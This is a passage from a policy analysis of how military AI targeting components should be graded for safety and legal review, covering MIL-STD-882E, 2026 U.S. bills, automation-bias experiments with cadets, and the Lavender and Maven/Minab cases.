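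The maintenance predictor's grade depends on how mechanics use it. If it forecasts only gearbox trouble and mechanics inspect the gearbox anyway, it probably has no safety impact. If mechanics also rely on it to decide when to replace the brakes, a missed fault could kill the crew. The predictor would then be category 4 software with catastrophic consequences and an index of 3, the same as a detector with the lighter grade. The safety standard covers every kind of harm, including harm to the army's own drivers, so a high grade doesn't mean that lawyers or senior officials should review the program. An army that wanted to grade components by their role in attacks would need a separate severity scale for wrongful strikes.

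The standard makes it hard to avoid intensive review by splitting software into pieces. Engineers grade a software function "in context with its system behavior", and a function can run across several programs. If a contractor put a small message-formatting program between the assignment tool and the launcher, the tool's grade would not change, because both programs would still belong to the function that launches the missile.

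The standard also ranks ways of reducing a hazard from most to least effective, starting with designs that eliminate the hazard and ending with procedures, training and protective equipment, which all rely on people. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone. An instruction to check every target carefully belongs to that group. A launcher that physically cannot fire without the officer's approval is better because the lock is an engineered feature. But the lock only guarantees that somebody approves, and the officer's ability to spot the bus still depends on training and procedure.

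Some of the required work suits AI poorly. Engineers can read every line of an image detector's code without learning why it confuses a painted bus with a military transport, because its behaviour comes mostly from the numbers it learned in training. Analysing the detector's requirements may be more useful than analysing its code. The requirements would have to specify how often the detector is allowed to mistake a bus for a military transport, in what weather and among how many civilian vehicles, and testers could then check whether the detector meets those limits.

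Grading makes mistakes about the boundary less serious. When components are either in or out, one that is wrongly left out gets no intensive review. With grading, if an engineer wrongly puts the image detector in category 4 instead of category 3, the detector misses a design analysis but still gets in-depth tests. But a program wrongly placed in category 5, the bottom of the scale, gets no safety work, so a second opinion would help most there.

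### The Coons-Reed bill

In June 2026 several members of Congress tried to write rules for military AI into law. One bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), came from two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and has the number S. 4707. It would require the Pentagon to sort both autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" into two levels:

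| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Little to no risk to human life or safety if it fails | Moderate to high risk to human life or safety if it fails |
| AI capability | Little to no risk from damage to data or to operational support if it fails | Uses records protected by US privacy or health-data rules, or its failure would severely affect the mission it is meant to perform |

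The levels for AI capabilities, unlike those for weapons, don't depend on the danger to people. A program that handles soldiers' medical records would be level 2 because of the records. The image detector would be level 2 only if its failure severely affected its mission. Its failure probably would, but so would the failure of almost any program whose mission is defined as the job it does. If the maintenance predictor's mission is to predict repairs, its failure defeats the mission entirely. If its mission is to support the battery in combat, its failure has little effect. The bill doesn't specify how broadly to define a mission.

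*Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill by Coons and Reed (2026), describes the two levels as "scaling human oversight requirements to the level of risk posed". But the bill's main duties apply to both levels, and the only separate duty at level 2 is a privacy assessment for AI capabilities. The levels might still influence how much human judgment officials consider appropriate, but a reviewer who read only the bill would find the same checklist for the image detector and the maintenance predictor.

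Under that checklist, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify each system twice. The first check would come before prototyping or formal development, earlier than under Directive 3000.09, which allows prototyping without senior approval. It would cover much the same points as the directive's first senior review: human judgment, limits on time and area, risks to bystanders, safeguards against failure, test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second check would come before fielding. The under secretary would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and, as under the directive, look for evidence instead of plans, including an updated legal review and a way to monitor for changes. Separately, the Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that systems are tested realistically against an enemy who adapts.

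A verification would last three years and cover substantially similar variants. If the Pentagon had 900 AI tools in use, renewals alone would come to about 300 a year, each needing engineers and lawyers who are already scarce.

The checklist also fits many of these tools badly, because the directive uses it for autonomous weapons. Neither a repair forecast nor the image detector engages anything, so nobody can verify that it "completes engagements" in the right area. The detector's effect on risks to bystanders is still well worth checking.

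It is unclear how much software the bill covers. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", but it does adopt a 2020 law's definition of "artificial intelligence", which includes machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations. All six of the battery's components fit that definition. The bill has no exemption for AI whose output does not directly control a weapon.

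Two of the bill's ten exceptions come close. One covers unarmed platforms, such as a drone that carries only a camera. The other covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could include an image detector on a server at headquarters. This second exception contradicts the sentence that introduces the list, which describes all ten exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon systems. Taken literally, it exempts nothing, but a looser reading would exempt most of the AI capabilities that the rest of the bill would have the under secretary verify. The sponsors probably copied it from the directive, where it works because the directive covers only weapon systems. If Congress wants the detector reviewed, it should delete this exception or limit it to software that plays no part in choosing targets.

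Another exception could remove some of the most autonomous weapons from the bill's requirements. It covers a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the defense secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees in Congress, any of which could object within 30 days.

### How the other bills define their scope

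Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on June 8, the same day as the Coons-Reed bill. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". The battery would therefore have to meet the bill's rules on design, testing and record-keeping even with the officer in place. Senior officials would have to approve only some of the covered systems, and semi-autonomous weapons that cannot work autonomously would be exempt. That exemption is stricter than the directive's, which depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon.

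The word "or" in the Schiff bill could undo this arrangement. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets without further intervention, while the bill defines it as one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. The battery's image detector identifies vehicles without an operator's help, so under the bill the battery would be autonomous and would need senior approval. But the bill also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify targets by itself, so the battery fits that definition too, which does not lead to senior review. Changing "or" to "and" would fix the conflict, if Schiff did not mean to send every weapon with an image detector to senior officials.

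Schiff uses a much wider scope for prohibitions. A "covered artificial intelligence capability" is any AI that the Pentagon designs, buys or uses, or that others use on its behalf or share with it. No such AI may, for example, infer a person's religion or remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons. This difference in scope makes sense because a prohibition can apply to a payroll program without anyone reviewing it first, while reviewing every payroll program would occupy staff who could be examining image detectors.

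Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed banning the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Because the ban is defined by task, it would cover a program that only suggests targets as well as one that controls a missile. In 2023, a group that included Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, sought a narrower rule that would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would not cover programs that only suggest targets.

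### The defence bill for 2027

Most of these ideas had a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. The Republican majority accepted text that, according to the Arms Control Association, largely follows the Coons-Reed bill. The draft also includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats.

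The committee's draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and specify some of what human judgment requires: operators who can supervise and stop a system, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

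A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee took a different approach. Its list of provisions would update policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, create a programme for reporting AI incidents, and set up a framework for deploying AI models quickly. The policy would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The examples include developing targets and matching weapons to them.

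This wording covers decision support more clearly than the Coons-Reed bill does. It includes the battery's first four components and leaves out the maintenance predictor unless its forecasts affect the choice of weapon. But it would only require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines, so officials could include the image detector and still decide that it needs very little review. The Coons-Reed bill requires a demanding review but doesn't make clear which software must undergo it. A law that combined the House's scope with graded duties would be better than either.

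The House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise between the two chambers' versions. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels and on alternative ways to test new systems. Its titles on procurement and research contain no section on grading AI components. Both chambers still had to pass the compromise and the president had to sign it, so the wording in the June and July drafts did not yet bind the Pentagon.

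### "Principal basis" and "material influence"

Rules based on influence need a threshold. A US framework from October 2024, issued under President Joe Biden's security memorandum on AI, set extra requirements for AI whose output served as a "principal basis" for a decision that could create serious risks, for example to safety or human rights. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. It classes AI in certain sensitive civilian fields, such as hiring and policing, as high-risk, but exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the missile battery and can serve only as an example of how to write such a rule.

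A hypothetical experiment shows how far apart the thresholds are. Testers show officers 200 recorded scenes of a school bus. In half of them the image detector labels the bus correctly, and in the other half the testers change the label to "military truck". The officers approve a strike in 2 of the first 100 scenes and 42 of the second. If the two sets of scenes are otherwise alike, then

influence = 42% − 2% = 40 percentage points

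An influence of 40 points is material by any ordinary meaning of the word, but a developer could dispute that the label was a principal basis for the officers' decisions. The officers rejected 58 of the 100 false labels, so the developer could say that they relied mainly on their own judgment. The developer could also point out that officers act on the weapon-assignment tool's proposal and never see the detector's output by itself. The more steps a chain has, the easier it is to deny that any one component was a principal basis for the final decision. "Material influence" is therefore the better threshold for targeting software, even though it covers more programs.

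The European exemption also has a gap. Preparatory tasks are among the kinds of work that may qualify, and the act's introductory text gives examples such as indexing files and translating documents. A developer could describe drawing boxes around vehicles as preparation for a human assessment too. The act limits this by classing any system that profiles people as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it also requires a developer who claims the exemption to record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

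The American framework lost its basis when President Donald Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's. The new memorandum set a 120-day deadline, which fell on October 3, for standard methods of testing national security AI. Such tests could measure a component's influence, but a testing method alone does not determine how much review each component needs. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, uses a more general principle and calls for checks in proportion to risk.

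### Can anyone measure influence in advance?

Influence is harder to measure than the bus experiment suggests. Officers who know they are being tested may look more carefully at the pictures, and they may have ten minutes for each scene in the test but little more than one in a war. Average influence can hide the cases that matter most, because a detector that changes few decisions about tanks might change many about buses. Developers would also need a working system and trained officers to run the experiment, but some of the analysis that depends on the grade should take place while the system is still being designed.

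Testing components one at a time can also understate the influence of redundant ones. Suppose the army adds a second image model to check the first. Testers change the first model's label to "military truck" and leave the second model's label correct. The officers notice the disagreement and approve only 5 of 100 strikes, compared with 2 when both labels are correct. Changing only the second model's label gives the same result. Each model seems to have little influence, so each might get a light review. But if both were trained on similar pictures, the same paint could cause both to give the wrong label, and the officers would again approve about 42 strikes. Testers therefore have to change the outputs of related components together and give the whole group the higher grade.

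Developers also have reasons to prefer a low grade. Under MIL-STD-882E, moving the image detector from category 3 to category 4, "influential", removes the need for an analysis of its design. It also lowers the risk assigned to leaving required work undone from "serious" to "medium". The standard requires a representative of the future users to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but not a medium one. A contractor that labels the detector "influential" could therefore save money and skip required work without the users' agreement. The programme manager could object, but is accountable for the project's cost and schedule.

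Armed forces can presume that any component whose output can reach a strike decision belongs in category 3, and require a developer who wants a lower grade to produce evidence, such as results from an experiment like the one with the bus. This would work well for early designs, which would keep the higher grade until there was evidence for a lower one. Some trivial programs, such as one that converts miles to kilometres, would start too high, but their developers could usually show quickly that simple tests find every fault that matters.

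Someone outside the project should decide whether that evidence is good enough. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be a natural choice, but the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget would leave it with few people to do the work. An outside grader also needs access to the design and the test data. The safety standard helps a little by giving the government access to the contractor's hazard record and rights to use the data in it.

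Audits after fielding could correct grades that turned out to be wrong. Auditors could use the records of targeting data and logic that the Senate committee's draft would require, along with the record of near misses, to see how often officers overruled the software and whether they were right to. Schiff's bill would add records of what the operators did. Auditors would need the rejected proposals as well as the strikes, because approved strikes alone can't show how often officers rejected a proposal.

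Even a good audit can miss rare errors. If auditors check 100 randomly chosen approvals and find no wrong targets, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. At 1,000 strikes a day, a 3% error rate would mean 30 wrong strikes a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 approvals without finding an error and establish what the missile hit in each case. An army that fields a detector after a light review and plans to correct the grade later might therefore make many wrong strikes before an audit showed that the grade was too low.

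## Whether human approval justifies lighter review

Most of the rules described so far require less review when a person approves each strike. Under Directive 3000.09, such systems don't need senior review, and under the military safety standard, their software gets a slightly lower grade. The usual reason is that advisory software, unlike an autonomous weapon, can cause harm only if a person acts on its mistakes. Blanchard and Bruun call this an indirect risk.

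Blanchard and Bruun also describe how this difference can disappear, because operators who are rushed or trust the software too much may approve whatever it recommends. The army is then using a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon, although a person still formally authorizes each attack. So the case for lighter review depends on how many wrong targets that person rejects.

### What the approving officer needs

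An exemption for advisory software assumes that the officer will catch most of its mistakes. To do that, the officer needs four things:

- **Time** to examine each target at the pace the army really works.
- **Independent information**, meaning evidence that could show the software to be wrong and that does not come from the same source as its output.
- **Competence** to tell a right output from a wrong one with that evidence.
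- **Authority** to refuse, so that a refusal stops the strike and doesn't damage the officer's career.

Because the officer needs all four at once, small gaps add up. Suppose that each is present for 90% of the software's mistakes, and that the gaps are unrelated. Then

share of mistakes caught = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

If the software handles 1,000 targets and gets 50 of them wrong, about 17 wrong strikes still happen. If the gaps in the officer's review all fell on the same targets, perhaps during one chaotic night, the officer would catch 90% of the mistakes, but the other five would happen close together.

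Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. The image detector in the earlier example flagged 189 objects, 99 of them wrongly. One officer who checked them all would need:

| Time for each target | Total time |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63 minutes |
| 72 seconds | 3 hours 47 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 31.5 hours |

The shortest time, 20 seconds, comes from a press report on Israel's Lavender system. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. In 20 seconds, an officer can look at a picture but can hardly compare it with an older one or call the drone crew. Ten minutes might be enough to do both, but four officers would then need a full eight-hour shift to check the trucks, and many of the trucks would have driven away by the end of it.

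An army can buy time by adding officers. That doesn't help if they all look at the same misleading picture.

### Experiments with pictures of aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

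Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

These figures measure reliance, not error, because someone who switches after good advice has done the right thing. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance.

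Future officers did better on the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main result uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

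| Easier rounds with advice from an AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row matters most for review because the first row also counts rounds in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The margins of error are fairly wide, running from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but this is still good evidence that some groups resist bad advice much better than others. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, though the estimate adjusts for that.

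The alarming figure in the last row is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues describe counting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so there would be about 524 rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it. For the same reason, 8.3% probably understates how often cadets gave up a right answer for a wrong one, since some of them were already wrong when they received the bad advice.

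The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing" as when testing was supposedly still going on. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Adjusting trust to test results is sensible, but it weakens the case for an exemption because it depends on someone having done the tests. If an army tests the image detector lightly because an officer will check it, the officer loses the best guide to how much checking it needs.

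More accurate software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a detector's error rate from 5% to 1%. With 1,000 targets, the old detector made 50 mistakes, and an officer who caught 80% of them let through 10. The new detector makes only 10 mistakes, so the army is no worse off even if the officer stops checking. Better software is therefore usually still worth having, but the officer may end up contributing nothing without anyone noticing.

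The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a headquarters. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks, and were not under fire. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

### Crews that trusted the machine too much or too little

Air defence provides some of the clearest real cases. In 2003, American Patriot batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft, and partly to operators defaulting to the automated settings, as their organization had taught them to do.

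In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies such incidents alongside accidents with Tesla cars and airliners, and recommends better training, design and procedures. The two air-defence cases also suggest that an army should measure both how often the approving officer accepts a wrong output and how often he or she rejects a right one. An officer who rejected every output would never accept a wrong one, but would also reject a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian.

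### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Abraham reported that the system rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a certain rating became a proposed target. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

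The Israeli military denied this, saying it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it had cleared for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, summarizes Israel's position as an argument about the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets just as they would without AI. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration and does not assume it is true.

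The 20-second figure is especially doubtful. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval in seconds were probably wrong, and cite a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

If the magazine's account is right, more time would not have solved the problem, because the officer checked only that the target was male. That check screens out women nominated by mistake, but a civilian man passes it as easily as a militant does. At a 10% error rate, about 19 of 189 people would be wrongly nominated, and an officer who spent ten minutes confirming that each person was male would still approve nearly all of those 19.

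According to the Israeli account, independent analysts provide what that check lacks. The number of proposed names they rejected, and their reasons, would show how well this worked. Kahn and colleagues' explanation raises a different problem. If a commander accepts lower ratings, more civilians will end up on the list, and an officer who sees one name at a time may not know that the standard has changed. Someone has to review the rating threshold before any name reaches an approver.

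### Maven and the school in Minab

Senior US officials have confirmed that AI helped choose targets in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help select weapons. Officials also say that commanders decide on every strike.

The language model Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since an officer can turn a point of interest into a target.

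Most of what the public knows about mistakes comes from one attack on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is not a court verdict.

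The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the event "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by November 26, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on the war's results, so everything known about the findings comes from leaks.

The leaks agree that the intelligence was old. US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Just Security traces the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. They disagree about how much AI had to do with it:

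- In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view.
- Later, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, as EconoTimes relates.

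Both accounts could be true. The database entry was wrong long before the war, and Maven may have included it in a list of recommendations that looked more current than it was.

The approving officers apparently lacked independent information. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database, according to a Chinese digest of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target. They could have approved it even after a longer review.

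凤凰网 also reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. If the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, a type of error that the West Point experiment could not measure.

Another leak is hard to reconcile with this account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program or to different people. If CNN's sources are right, the main problem was haste, and a better detector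 would not have fixed it. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and nobody has reported that the software launched the attack by itself. So a person probably approved the strike, and the approval step did not prevent it. One case can't show how often approval fails. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how many wrong targets officers removed from the lists, and no such figure is public.

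Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made since the strike. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff must also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

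These changes could give the approving officer much better information, but they also add another AI component whose mistakes matter. If the new check misses one outdated record in five, officers who have learned to rely on it may approve targets based on those records with more confidence than before. An army should therefore test how many outdated records the check misses, even though the check only advises people and is meant to protect civilians.

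Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### What the law expects of someone who verifies a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian, a civilian object or anything under special protection. This duty applies to every attack and is separate from the Article 36 review of new weapons. Wolf considers it likely to be customary law, in which case it also binds the United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol.

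Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew under fire may have seconds to identify a vehicle, while staff planning an attack on a building that has been in a database for years can usually check a recent photograph first. The law sets no minimum time for these checks and no maximum error rate, and an honest mistake does not by itself prove a violation.

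The duty begins well before the officer sees a proposal. Wolf divides the use of targeting software into stages and argues that precautions belong at all of them. In the missile battery, they might look like this:

| Stage | In the battery | An example of a precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the army may lawfully attack | Enemy military vehicles | A lawyer checks that the category is lawful and clear |
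| Choosing a method of classification | An image detector, followed by an officer | Testers compare its mistakes with those of human analysts |
| Choosing the features to look for | Shape, markings, heat | Testers check which civilian vehicles share them |
| Classifying each object | "Military truck", 70% | The army requires a higher score or a second sensor |
| Identifying and locating the target | The tracker's current position | Someone confirms that it is still the same vehicle |

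The officer's approval comes after most of this. If the army chose poor features, so that a painted school bus matches the description of a military transport, the officer has only a few minutes to discover the problem. Wolf argues that human oversight remains essential, but that precautions outside the operator's control are possible and sometimes necessary to comply with the law. An army that could feasibly test the detector but relied on the officer alone would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

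How far a person may rely on an AI's output when making a legal judgment remains unsettled. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether advice based on probabilities erodes a duty that depends on the particular circumstances of each attack. The officer deciding about one truck would be relying on a 70% score that describes how the detector performs on many similar images.

### When approval could support lighter review

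An army could reasonably ask for lighter review of an advisory component if it measured how well its officers catch that component's mistakes. It could derive a measure from each of the officer's needs.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long officers spend on each target, especially in the busiest hour | Approvals speed up as the queue grows |
| Independent information | Where the officer's evidence came from, and how old it was | It all comes from the same drone or the same old record |
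| Competence | How many planted false targets officers reject, and how many genuine ones | Officers can't do the task without the software's label |
| Authority | What happened after each refusal | Commanders overrule most refusals, or nobody ever refuses |

The planted targets are the most informative because ordinary records are ambiguous. If officers approve every target for a month, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking them. Testers can find out which by adding known mistakes to a realistic exercise, with the launcher disconnected. The mistakes should include false labels, but also old records and missing warnings, since Minab seems to have involved those.

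The share of mistakes that officers must catch depends on the workload, and follows from the earlier formula for wrong strikes. With *N* targets a day, an error rate of *e* and at most *T* acceptable wrong strikes a day,

share that officers must catch = 1 − *T* / (*N* × *e*)

A Pentagon official gave an average of about 340 targets a day for the Iran war. At that rate, software with a hypothetical error rate of 5% would make 17 mistakes a day, and officers would have to catch about 94% of them to keep wrong strikes to one a day. At 1,000 targets a day, they would have to catch 98%, with less time for each target. In the hypothetical experiment with the school bus, officers rejected only 58% of the false labels.

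The test is practical. If officers reject all of 49 planted mistakes, testers can be about 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 94%. At the same 5% planting rate, the queue would hold 980 targets, which 20 officers could review in a little over eight hours at ten minutes per target. Showing a catch rate above 98% would take 149 planted mistakes and about three such days. Testers would have to hide the purpose of the exercise as well as they could, because officers who are looking for planted mistakes will catch more of them.

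Even a very good result would not justify skipping tests of the software. The formula includes the error rate *e*, which can be known for the image detector only by measuring it under realistic conditions. Officers also need to know the error rate, as the cadets' behaviour suggests. Lighter review could more sensibly mean skipping approval by senior officials, or shortening the legal review to concentrate on how officers use the tool.

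Lighter review should also apply only under the conditions tested. An army that tested its officers at ten minutes per target would need to retest them, or put the detector through full review, before asking them to work at 72 seconds per target.

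## Whether a system boundary holds when software is changed or reused

If an army tests its officers and its image detector together, and then gives the detector a lighter review, it knows how the detector performs in that battery at that pace. But someone may later change a setting, install a new version, fit the component to another weapon, or give a general-purpose model a job nobody planned for. Most reviews begin when an army develops or buys something, so they can easily miss these changes.

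### A switch from manual to automatic fire

One of the two fatal Patriot accidents of 2003 involved the missile system's auto-fire mode, in which it engages targets without waiting for the operator. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that a crew saw what looked like an incoming missile, and an officer ordered the launchers switched from standby to ready. Because the system was in auto-fire mode, it launched two missiles although nobody had given an order to fire, and they killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter.

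A review that covered only manual mode would have missed this. The missile battery could have the same problem if the choice between "officer approves" and "launch unless cancelled" is only a menu setting. Reviewers should therefore examine the most autonomous setting the equipment allows, even if the army promises not to use it. If that is too much work, the army can have that setting removed, though it may need it when more targets appear than its officers can handle.

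Changes to less conspicuous settings matter too. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90 of 100 real targets and 99 other objects. Suppose a commander complains about missed vehicles, and a technician lowers the confidence score at which the detector flags an object. It now flags 95 real targets, but its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%, so it also flags 297 other objects. Only 24% of its flags are right, down from 48%. At 72 seconds each, one officer needs nearly eight hours to check them all, up from less than four. The evidence for the detector's lighter review no longer applies, even though the model is unchanged.

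### An updated model

Engineers often retrain image detectors, and they should, because enemies repaint their trucks and buy new ones. But an update can make a detector more dangerous even if its average score improves.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 military trucks | 45 (5%) | 27 (3%) |
| School buses labelled as military trucks, out of 100 | 1 (1%) | 4 (4%) |
| Errors on all 1,000 vehicles | 46 (4.6%) | 31 (3.1%) |

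In this hypothetical test, the new version makes a third fewer errors but mistakes four of the 100 buses for trucks, up from one. With so few buses, the increase could be chance. A tester would need perhaps 1,000 buses to be sure, and nobody will collect that many unless the rules require separate error rates for civilian vehicles.

When a weapon's software changes, Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing, which reruns earlier tests to check that safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states and test each one. Senior review is repeated only after a substantial change. The legal trigger for review is vaguer, since Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method but doesn't define when an altered one becomes new. In a Lieber Institute article, Vestner and Borgesano look to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance, because those weapons also keep changing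 after lawyers have approved them.

For the battery's detector, a sensible rule might look like this:

| Change | Fresh technical tests | Fresh legal review |
|---|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves every label on a fixed set of images the same | A rerun of the old tests | No |
| Retraining on new pictures of the same types of vehicle | Error rates for each type, including civilian ones | If any rate is worse than the one the lawyer relied on |
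| A new category of target, such as people on foot | Full tests in realistic conditions | Yes |
| A different model from another supplier | Full tests of the detector and of the whole chain | Yes |

Testers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, not just with the previous one. If every monthly update changes the labels on a random 2% of the test images, no single update looks substantial. But after a year, about 22% of the images will have had their labels changed at least once (1 − 0.98¹²).

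New versions are easier to identify with large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself and that Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so the company trains a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers before they approve it for operations. Reviewers can reassess the system at this point, but the order does not describe how demanding the tests are or whether they cover targeting.

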